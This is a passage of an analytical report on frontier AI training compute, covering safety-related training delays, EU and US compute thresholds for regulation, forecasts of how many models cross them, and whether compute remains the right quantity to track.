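D(t) is the delay, in years, that still affects the developer's runs at time t. If the developer catches up, D returns to zero and the effect is a temporary dip; otherwise, the effect is a small downward level shift. The company has announced the length of the delay, so it does not add a parameter to estimate.

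At 5x a year, a six-week delay lowers compute by 0.08 OOM, or 17 percent, compared with the old trend.

| Event | How to code it | Effect at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Delay of two weeks | −0.03 OOM |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Delay of at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August | −0.02 OOM or more |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Delay of several weeks, tested at three and six | −0.04 to −0.08 OOM |
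| Anthropic's delayed pre-training | Delay of at least six weeks | −0.08 OOM or more |

The two OpenAI delays may overlap, so adding them together could count some of the same time twice. All the effects are far smaller than the assumed scatter of 0.25 OOM, so even the longest delay would be undetectable in a single run, and none could explain a tenfold shortfall from the trend. The delays also came too late to explain why no larger run was known by mid-2026.

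The delay should be recorded at the model's expected release date because the compute series uses release dates. If Anthropic starts pre-training in January 2027 and the run lasts nearly eight months, as the trend suggests, the effect should appear in the second half of 2027. A quarterly series may exaggerate the effect. If planned release dates are spread evenly, a six-week delay has a 46 percent chance of moving a model into the next quarter, leaving the original quarter with a smaller model or none. An analyst should mark the original quarter as affected by a delay before interpreting a low value as a fall in compute.

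The delay may also have no detectable effect. The company keeps receiving chips while it waits, and if its compute grows 4x a year, six weeks adds 17 percent. If it used all the new chips, it could start a larger run than planned and make up for most of the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, and that Amodei expected this to recover part of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, so D may need revising.

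Some changes will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning, which takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, including to generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. If the total number of chips is fixed and nearly all of a run is inference, the run must shrink by up to 17 percent, or 0.08 OOM. A six-week delay has an equally large effect, but the reduction from monitoring lasts as long as the monitoring does, so an analyst should code it as a level shift.

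Repeated delays would reduce the growth rate itself. If each fivefold increase in compute normally takes a year and every new generation requires six extra weeks of safety work, annual growth falls from 5x to 4.2x. One delay in 2026 is not evidence of slower growth unless similar delays occur before the next two or three generations.

Adjusting only for delays would bias the estimated trend upwards, because known events can also speed up training, and those gains would be counted as part of the trend. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who adjusts for a six-week delay should also adjust for a sudden gain in chips, using the same rule to decide which events count, and should set that rule before looking at the next compute estimate.

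## How growth estimates set and revise compute thresholds

The largest training run in December 2026 probably used between 5×10^26 and 5×10^27 FLOP. The main AI laws with compute thresholds apply from 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and these thresholds don't update automatically. When to change them, and by how much, depends on how fast training compute is growing and whether the latest record will last.

### The thresholds in force

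The EU uses two training compute thresholds to apply its AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a very narrow model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose.

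The higher threshold is in the EU AI Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then treats it as a model with systemic risk, so its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

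In the United States, state laws still use the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
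| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature |
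| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports from large developers | State legislature |

The federal government used 10^26 as a threshold twice, but neither rule is still in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that level, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last days in office, placed controls on models above the same level. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the framework.

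#### The European review

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models. The Commission can make the change by delegated act, without reopening the whole law, but the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by three more. At 5x a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.2 over those six months.

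The Commission has been considering changing the threshold since at least mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but left Article 51 unchanged, and the official online text still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November.

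### How long a threshold lasts

If the largest runs grow by a factor g each year, the time they take to get from one threshold, T₁, to a higher one, T₂, is

years = log(T₂ ÷ T₁) ÷ log(g)

The same growth rate determines how far a threshold must rise to keep pace with the frontier. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest known model was Gemini Ultra, at about 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the Act's threshold. The last column of the table gives the threshold that would keep that ratio three years later.

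| Growth per year | Time for a tenfold rise | Equivalent threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.4 years | 1.3×10^27 |
| 4x | 1.7 years | 6.4×10^26 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 years | 1.6×10^26 |

Using Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, would give a threshold of 10^26. The threshold therefore varies by a factor of 13 depending on the method, and the highest one would exempt every model with a public compute estimate.

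The formula gives the time the trend line takes to rise from one threshold to the next, which can differ from the time between the first models above each threshold. On Epoch AI's list of large models, GPT-4 was the first above 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, at 2.1×10^25. Grok 3 was the first above 10^26, in February 2025, at 4.6×10^26. Compute grew 5.0x a year between the two models, so the formula gives 17 months, but the actual gap was 23 months because Grok 3 exceeded its threshold by a larger factor than GPT-4 did. A regulator who scheduled a review using only the trend line would have been about half a year early.

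### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this for the EU threshold and for the 10^26 of the Diffusion Framework. They started with the total compute available for AI and divided it among models:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3x, the past growth of total training compute in Epoch AI's database, and 3.4x, from a forecast of chip supply and use. The lower rate gets three times the weight, a choice that Kumar and Manning call subjective.
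2. Training of released models takes 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest run takes between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute.
4. If x is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, models of size x or smaller take a share x^k of training compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90 percent, and those in the next factor of ten take 9 percent.
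5. The program draws random models in each size range until they use up its compute, and repeats the whole calculation 1,000 times.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts its calculation with the largest training run, which grows 4.6x a year. It assumes that the number of notable models with compute estimates will grow 18 percent a year and draws their sizes from the distribution since 2010. It also varies spending, the number of models and how many come near the frontier.

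The table compares the medians. All counts are cumulative. The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90 percent intervals, and those for Epoch AI run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

| Date | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
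| End of 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Not given |
| End of 2029 | Not given | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

In both forecasts, the number of new models passing each threshold rises every year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that 32 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

Both teams also tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, which they regard as considerable evidence for the forecast. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test covered years already used to fit it. Epoch AI ran a harder test by predicting the number of new models in 2024 from earlier data. Across four thresholds, its predictions were off by an average of five models using data up to 2022, and 8.5 using data up to 2019.

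The number of models a law covers could be higher or lower than either forecast. Models released only in China don't fall under the AI Act, and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

#### Counts so far

Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Linear interpolation between Kumar and Manning's medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives 34 for the same date. This agreement is encouraging but was easy to achieve, because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and already knew of about 30 such models. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out, so the true count could have been as high as 55.

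Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, which was released after the list ends, brings the total to three. This is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's forecast of ten. Missing data may explain some of the shortfall, because eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate and developers have disclosed little since it ended.

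Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. This is a reason for caution about the forecasts, because Epoch AI's median scenario assumed the number would grow by 18 percent a year. Epoch AI had already seen a slight fall since 2021 in the number of notable models with known compute, and attributed most of it to delays in collecting data.

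Many models are close to the EU threshold. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, nine are below 2×10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so some of those nine may not have crossed the threshold. The French developer Mistral has two models on the list, at 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25. A threshold of 3×10^25 would have exempted both, and one of 10^26 would have covered only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 of the 25.

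#### If growth slows or a record was a one-off

Kumar and Manning repeated their forecast with other weights on the two growth rates. The table gives their medians for the end of 2028.

| Growth of total AI compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 4.1x | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 4.9x | 195 | 101 | 41 |

The growth rate matters most for thresholds near the frontier. Going from the slowest growth case to the fastest raises the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by 30 percent but nearly triples the number above 10^27 FLOP.

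None of these cases covers growth as slow as 2.5x, but the structure of the model allows a rough calculation. With k equal to 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run take 90 percent of training compute, and a typical one is 1/√10 of the largest. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's compute, the number of models in that range is about

0.9 × √10 ÷ s ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

Total compute does not appear in the formula. The next factor of ten contains ten times less compute and models ten times smaller, so it holds the same number. Kumar and Manning's middle value for s is about 16 percent, which gives 18 models for each order of magnitude. Their simulation gives 14 to 16. Taking 15,

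new models a year above T ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ T)

The next table applies this to the end of 2028. It starts from Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2025 and treats Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, as that year's largest run. Counts are rounded to the nearest five.

| Growth of the largest run | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 185 | 100 | 50 |
| 4x | 175 | 95 | 40 |
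| 2.5x | 155 | 75 | 20 |
| None | 120 | 40 | 0 |

The 4x row is somewhat above Kumar and Manning's forecast, so the approximation is a little high. The last row is the most useful: even if the largest runs stopped growing, the number of models above 10^25 would more than double in three years, because other developers would keep releasing models between the threshold and the frontier. A regulator with a fixed threshold therefore has to prepare for more models whether or not growth is sustained.

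Mistaking a one-off training run for the frontier has about the same effect as misjudging growth by half. If Grok 4 had been a one-off at five times the trend, the 2025 frontier would have been 10^26 FLOP, and every count in the first two columns would fall by about 30. In fact, Grok 4 was slightly below a 5x trend from GPT-3.

### Fixed, scheduled and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold lets a developer work out years ahead whether a model will cross it, without anyone needing to know what competitors are training. It also suits the view that risk depends on the absolute amount of compute, since a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning leave open whether risk does depend on absolute compute. But a fixed threshold gets worse each year at singling out the most advanced models. The largest known training run already used 50 times the compute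 of the EU's threshold, and the largest run would have used almost 500 times as much as the threshold if growth had continued at 5x.

Lawmakers could instead write a schedule into the law, such as raising the threshold by a factor of s each year. Developers would still know the figure in advance, but the schedule depends on a growth forecast. If the compute used in the largest runs actually grows by a factor of g each year, the ratio of that compute to the threshold is multiplied by g ÷ s each year. With a 4x schedule and true growth of 5x, that ratio triples in five years. With true growth of 2.5x, a threshold that started at a tenth of the frontier overtakes it after 4.9 years, and the rule then covers no new models. At the same growth rate, a 5x schedule would overtake the frontier after 3.3 years.

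Basing the schedule on the low end of the growth estimate is therefore safer. The threshold will then probably rise too slowly, but a later revision can raise it. Lawmakers also need to set a review date well before the threshold could pass the frontier, because a halving of the growth rate can go undetected for seven quarters.

#### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A relative threshold covers every model within a set distance of the largest run. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set the threshold at the start of each quarter, based on the largest model at that date. The rule would then cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's training compute. Their forecasts for such rules are steady.

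| Distance from the largest run | Median new models a year, 2025 to 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 6 to 8 | 3 to 17 |
| 1 OOM | 14 to 16 | 7 to 35 |
| 1.5 OOM | 20 to 24 | 11 to 55 |

The steadiness mostly follows from the assumptions. The formula for the number of models near the frontier depends only on the largest run's share of compute, which Kumar and Manning draw from the same range each year. The historical counts are less regular. Epoch AI's database has 7 models within an order of magnitude of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning estimate 31 for 2024, when the largest new model was no bigger than the previous year's. When the frontier stops advancing, competitors catch up and a relative threshold covers more of their models. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 vary even more, from 3 models near the frontier to 56.

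The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. If it knew only that the largest run in December 2026 was between 5×10^26 and 5×10^27 FLOP, a threshold one order of magnitude lower could be anywhere from 5×10^25 to 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers could not tell whether the rule covered them if the threshold depended on a competitor's secret. The regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold.

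EU law already uses a relative measure for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and would be 1.7×10^26 for Grok 4. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

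### How one outlier moves a relative threshold

In the earlier hypothetical example, a January run sets a record of 5×10^26 FLOP when the trend is at 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the running maximum then jumps from 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP. If the run is a one-off, the threshold is five times too high in January, 2.2 times too high in July and correct again after a year.

Ordinary frontier models would stay covered throughout, because 10^26 is still above the threshold of 5×10^25. If the threshold were set only half an order of magnitude below the record, it would be 1.6×10^26, and every ordinary frontier model would fall below it for more than three months. The margin of a relative threshold should therefore be wider than the largest one-off that the regulator expects.

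If AlphaGo Zero's simulated games are counted in its training compute, a threshold an order of magnitude below that total would have failed badly, covering no new models for almost two years.

A regulator can limit the damage by changing the reference run. The next table continues the invented example, with errors given relative to a threshold that correctly follows the ordinary frontier. Each rule's margin already allows for the usual distance between its reference run and the largest run.

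| Reference run | Initial error after a one-off | Initial error after a level shift | What ends the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far | 5x too high | None | The trend catches up after a year |
| Geometric mean of the top five | 1.4x too high | 3.6x too low | New runs replace the old ones in the top five |
| Third-largest, one run per developer | None | 5x too low | Two more developers reach the new level |
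| Largest run that another developer has matched | None | 5x too low | One more developer reaches the new level |

The geometric mean reduces the effect of an outlier because each run has only a fifth of the weight in the average logarithm. The size of the record does not affect the third-largest run. Counting one run per developer matters here because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero would otherwise take the top two places. The last row applies the rule for one-off runs, including its deadline for a match.

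The more cautious rules all raise the threshold late after a lasting jump. In the example, the threshold is too low for a few months, so the regulator covers more models than intended. The running maximum keeps the threshold too high for longer than that, so the regulator covers too few.

### What each mistake costs

A fivefold error in the threshold is 0.7 orders of magnitude. At 15 new models a year per order of magnitude, that would misclassify about ten models a year. Raising the threshold fivefold after a one-off jump in training compute would wrongly exempt about ten models, while failing to raise it after a lasting jump would cover about ten that the rule was not meant for. Wrongly exempting a model is the more serious mistake because a later revision may not undo the harm.

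Let p be the probability that the jump will last, H the harm from raising the threshold after a one-off, and L the harm from leaving it unchanged after a lasting jump. Raising it does less expected harm if

p > H ÷ (H + L)

If wrongly raising the threshold and wrongly leaving it unchanged do equal harm, the regulator should raise it once a lasting jump is more likely than not. If wrongly raising it does four times as much harm, the probability of a lasting jump has to exceed 80 percent. In the invented example, if a lasting jump and a one-off were equally likely beforehand, a match after three months gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of a lasting jump. That is a probability of 88 percent, which would justify an increase in both cases. A match after six months gives only even odds, which would not justify an increase in either case.

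If the largest training runs keep growing 5x a year and the threshold stays fixed, each year will bring about ten more new models above it than the year before. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain a regulator's capacity. Besides raising the threshold, they suggest combining lighter duties for less risky models with more regulatory staff.

The AI Act provides ways to correct both mistakes. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission's FAQ lists being less capable than the most advanced models as one possible ground. As the frontier advances, more providers with models just above 10^25 should be able to make that argument, so the Act already supplements the fixed threshold with a relative test.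 But each case takes time, and the provider's duties apply from when the model crosses the threshold. If the argument succeeds, they end on the day the provider is notified of the decision.

A mistaken increase does less harm the further the threshold starts below the frontier. Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would put it at a fifth of Grok 4's compute, just as the 10^25 threshold was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's in 2023. That holds whether growth has since continued, slowed or stopped, so a regulator that only wants to follow the frontier could make this increase without first deciding whether growth has persisted. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would require confidence that undisclosed runs have kept growing. Even the smaller increase may be unwise, depending on how much more developers now get from the same compute.

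Raising a threshold can also remove data on the smaller runs that help an analyst detect a slowdown. In the EU, providers of models above 10^23 FLOP must document the compute they used and give the records to the Commission's AI Office on request, though some open-source models are exempt. The Commission could therefore raise the systemic-risk threshold and still collect most of the compute data. If a law has only one threshold, lawmakers could keep a low threshold for reporting compute and add a higher one for the expensive duties.

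### One crossing or several

Under the AI Act, a single crossing of the compute threshold requires the provider to notify the Commission. The provider has two weeks from the day the model meets the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will. Because developers plan compute in advance, they can notify the Commission before the training run is finished.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, takes persistence into account. A company counts as a gatekeeper only if it has an entrenched and durable position, or can be expected to gain one. The law presumes such a position when a service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

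That test makes sense for platforms because the concern is lasting market power. Applied to training compute, it would exempt the developers a regulator most wants to monitor. Suppose a developer came under the rule only after releasing a model above 10^25 FLOP in each of three calendar years. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have qualified at the end of 2025, after GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. xAI, the developer of the largest known run, first crossed the threshold with Grok 2 in 2024, so it would still have been outside the rule for most of 2026. At 5x growth per year, the largest run becomes 125 times bigger in three years.

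If a one-off training run produces a model with dangerous capabilities, they are just as dangerous even if nobody trains another model of that size for years. The duties attached to a model should therefore begin when a single model crosses the compute threshold, as they do in the AI Act.

The case for requiring repeated evidence is strong when changing the threshold itself, because one record run cannot show whether later runs will match it, and an increase affects every developer. Three years would again be too long to wait, but the regulator could wait until two or three developers reach the new level, or until the estimated trend has stayed above a set multiple of the threshold for several quarters. If compute grows 5x per year, waiting two quarters leaves the threshold too low by a factor of about 2.2.

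The notifications could supply much of that evidence. Each must contain the information needed to show that the model met the condition, so the Commission may receive compute figures that outside analysts have lacked since 2025. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Even without exact compute figures, outsiders could use the list to check forecasts of model counts if it included release dates.

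## Whether training compute is still the right quantity to track

A regulator who knows exactly how fast training compute is growing could still watch the wrong models. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and post-training and inference add capability that a count of pre-training operations misses. Compute is also only loosely linked to risk. According to *Beyond Training*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024 on the grounds that the relationship between training compute and risk can change over time and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk.

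### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3x a year when it calculated the best length for a training run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different method and estimated about 3.5x. The true uncertainty is wider than the gap between these figures. Epoch AI's interval for the best run length, 6.1 to 14.2 months, reflects uncertainty about both algorithms and chip prices. If all of that uncertainty came from algorithms, algorithmic efficiency could be improving by 1.7x to 5.3x a year.

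Suppose a regulator chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 because models of that size seemed capable enough to need oversight. Three years of progress at 3x a year make algorithms 27 times as efficient. In December 2026, a developer could therefore build an equally capable model with

10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7×10^23 FLOP

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 |
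|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 5x | 2.0×10^24 |
| 3x | 27x | 3.7×10^23 |
| 3.5x | 43x | 2.3×10^23 |
| 5.3x | 149x | 6.7×10^22 |

At all of these rates, some models as capable as the ones that worried the regulator now fall below the threshold. The calculation assumes that smaller developers know the latest methods and that those methods help small runs as much as large ones.

The regulator would have to divide the threshold by 3 each year to keep covering the same capability, or multiply it by 5 each year to keep pace with the frontier. After three years, the two policies would lead to thresholds of 3.7×10^23 and 1.3×10^27 FLOP, which differ by a factor of more than 3,000. An estimate of compute growth helps only with the policy of keeping pace with the frontier.

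Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower compute thresholds, but also as a reason to raise them, because more small developers can afford to exceed a fixed threshold. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips deliver 1.35x more computation per dollar each year, the cost of matching a given model falls about fourfold annually. In 2024, they estimated that the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run cost $7 million. At that rate, matching the resulting model would cost about $100,000 by 2027. A threshold low enough to cover that cheaper run would also cover many of the small firms and university groups that thresholds are supposed to exempt.

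### Post-training and inference

Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. Downstream developers may also fine-tune the same model many times, which would make repeated measurement impractical. But they acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, though its official count would hardly change.

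The claim that post-training compute is negligible was more convincing before the shift towards post-training that Epoch AI describes in its analysis of GPT-5. When post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out halves the total. The EU AI Act's explanatory text already counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards training compute. This count is more complete, but it still doesn't measure how much each operation contributes to capability.

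Inference is harder to include because it happens after the count has ended. A model can attempt a problem many times or reason at length before answering. *Beyond Training* suggests that, with enough inference, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a single-pass answer might need only 10^24. The paper also lists four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more inference, which is the only one that requires no further training.

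This approach is more attractive when there are fewer questions to answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so making 10,000 attempts at a question, each 10,000 tokens long, takes about 2×10^19 FLOP. Training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves enough compute to answer about 5 million questions this way. A company with many customers could soon use up that saving, but someone with a few valuable questions, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in a piece of software, would not.

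Regulators could monitor inference as well. Of the 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, 15 rely on technology that companies already use commercially. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a determined state.

### How far the initial-filter reply goes

Heim and Koessler grant that Hooker raises relevant problems but argue that she misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. In their view, a threshold is only an initial filter before testing. They suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users to identify the most widely used.

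Using compute as an initial filter addresses much of the objection that compute is loosely related to risk, because tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold. But a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is not tested. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models pose significant risks and leave part of that problem to other laws.

Efficiency gains let developers train capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more of them every year. Heim and Koessler expect this change to be gradual and want regulators to update their thresholds, but that requires a good estimate of how fast efficiency is improving. If a regulator lowered the threshold by a factor of 3 each year while efficiency improved by a factor of 5.3, the threshold would be 5.5 times too high after three years.

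Heim and Koessler's reply is least convincing for inference, because a count taken before release can't include the compute that users will later use for each answer. The number of users is a poor substitute, since a few users can use a lot of compute. Heim and Koessler also say that regulators will have a greater need for other metrics as scaling laws weaken.

### What a compute slowdown would do

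Even if compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, its growth may still determine how fast capabilities improve. Whitfill and colleagues examined this using the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

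Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments and A the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

- Capability: Y = F(A × C)
- Algorithmic progress: dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, log efficiency eventually grows λ ÷ β times as fast as log experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of research compute, and both past trends were steady, then

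growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

with both growth rates measured on a log scale. Halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to 14.

In this model, the efficiency gains that erode a threshold depend on compute growth. Suppose compute has grown 5x a year and efficiency 3x, and compute growth then falls to 2.5x. Efficiency growth would fall to about 1.9x, and the time horizon would double about every 12 months. If efficiency kept improving 3x a year, the time horizon would double about every nine months.

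Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings, Epoch AI's spending estimates, and some guesswork about chips and prices. Both research compute and the time horizon grew roughly exponentially. Growing together doesn't establish a cause, so the researchers also compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which share algorithms but differ in training compute. In each family, the log of the time horizon should rise linearly with the log of compute. After the researchers allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent when they also adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of data and parameters.

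The result is consistent with the model but far from decisive. It comes from two families, the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models. Other theories could also predict a constant slope.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown begins.

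The forecast assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they note that it rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster on the same chips. They also considered adding research labour to the model, which doesn't change the result if labour and compute grow at similar rates. However, automated researchers could multiply faster than chips.

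### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

A measure of how well pre-training worked would reflect both compute and efficiency. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures. For each token of a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

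log-perplexity = −average of ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to guessing between two equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The OpenAI figures below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the Microsoft figure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability linked to this level |
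|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 | Not given |
| OpenAI model tested on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data. A fit with two straight segments puts a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

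The sevenfold figure makes the pattern look clearer than it is. A slope of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026 adds up to a fall of about 0.07, but log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. According to thezvi, log-perplexity was little different for GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from post-training. The baseline was therefore an early drop followed by a near-plateau, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Thirteen models are also too few for the break test that Epoch AI applied to compute, which required at least ten models on each side of the break. Several successive models have improved since the break, which favours faster growth over a single jump, but they all come from one developer.

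OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The series doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It suggests that a complete stall in OpenAI's training compute since 2025 is somewhat less likely, but converting it into FLOP requires knowing how much the algorithms improved.

Developers can measure the log-perplexity of their own models directly, whereas published compute estimates can be off by a factor of 3 to 31. They can also score old models on the same text to create a time series at once. The 13 models amount to less than one a quarter, so there would still be gaps in the data for standard tests. To produce a regular series, developers would have to report the score of their best base model every quarter, whether or not they had released it.

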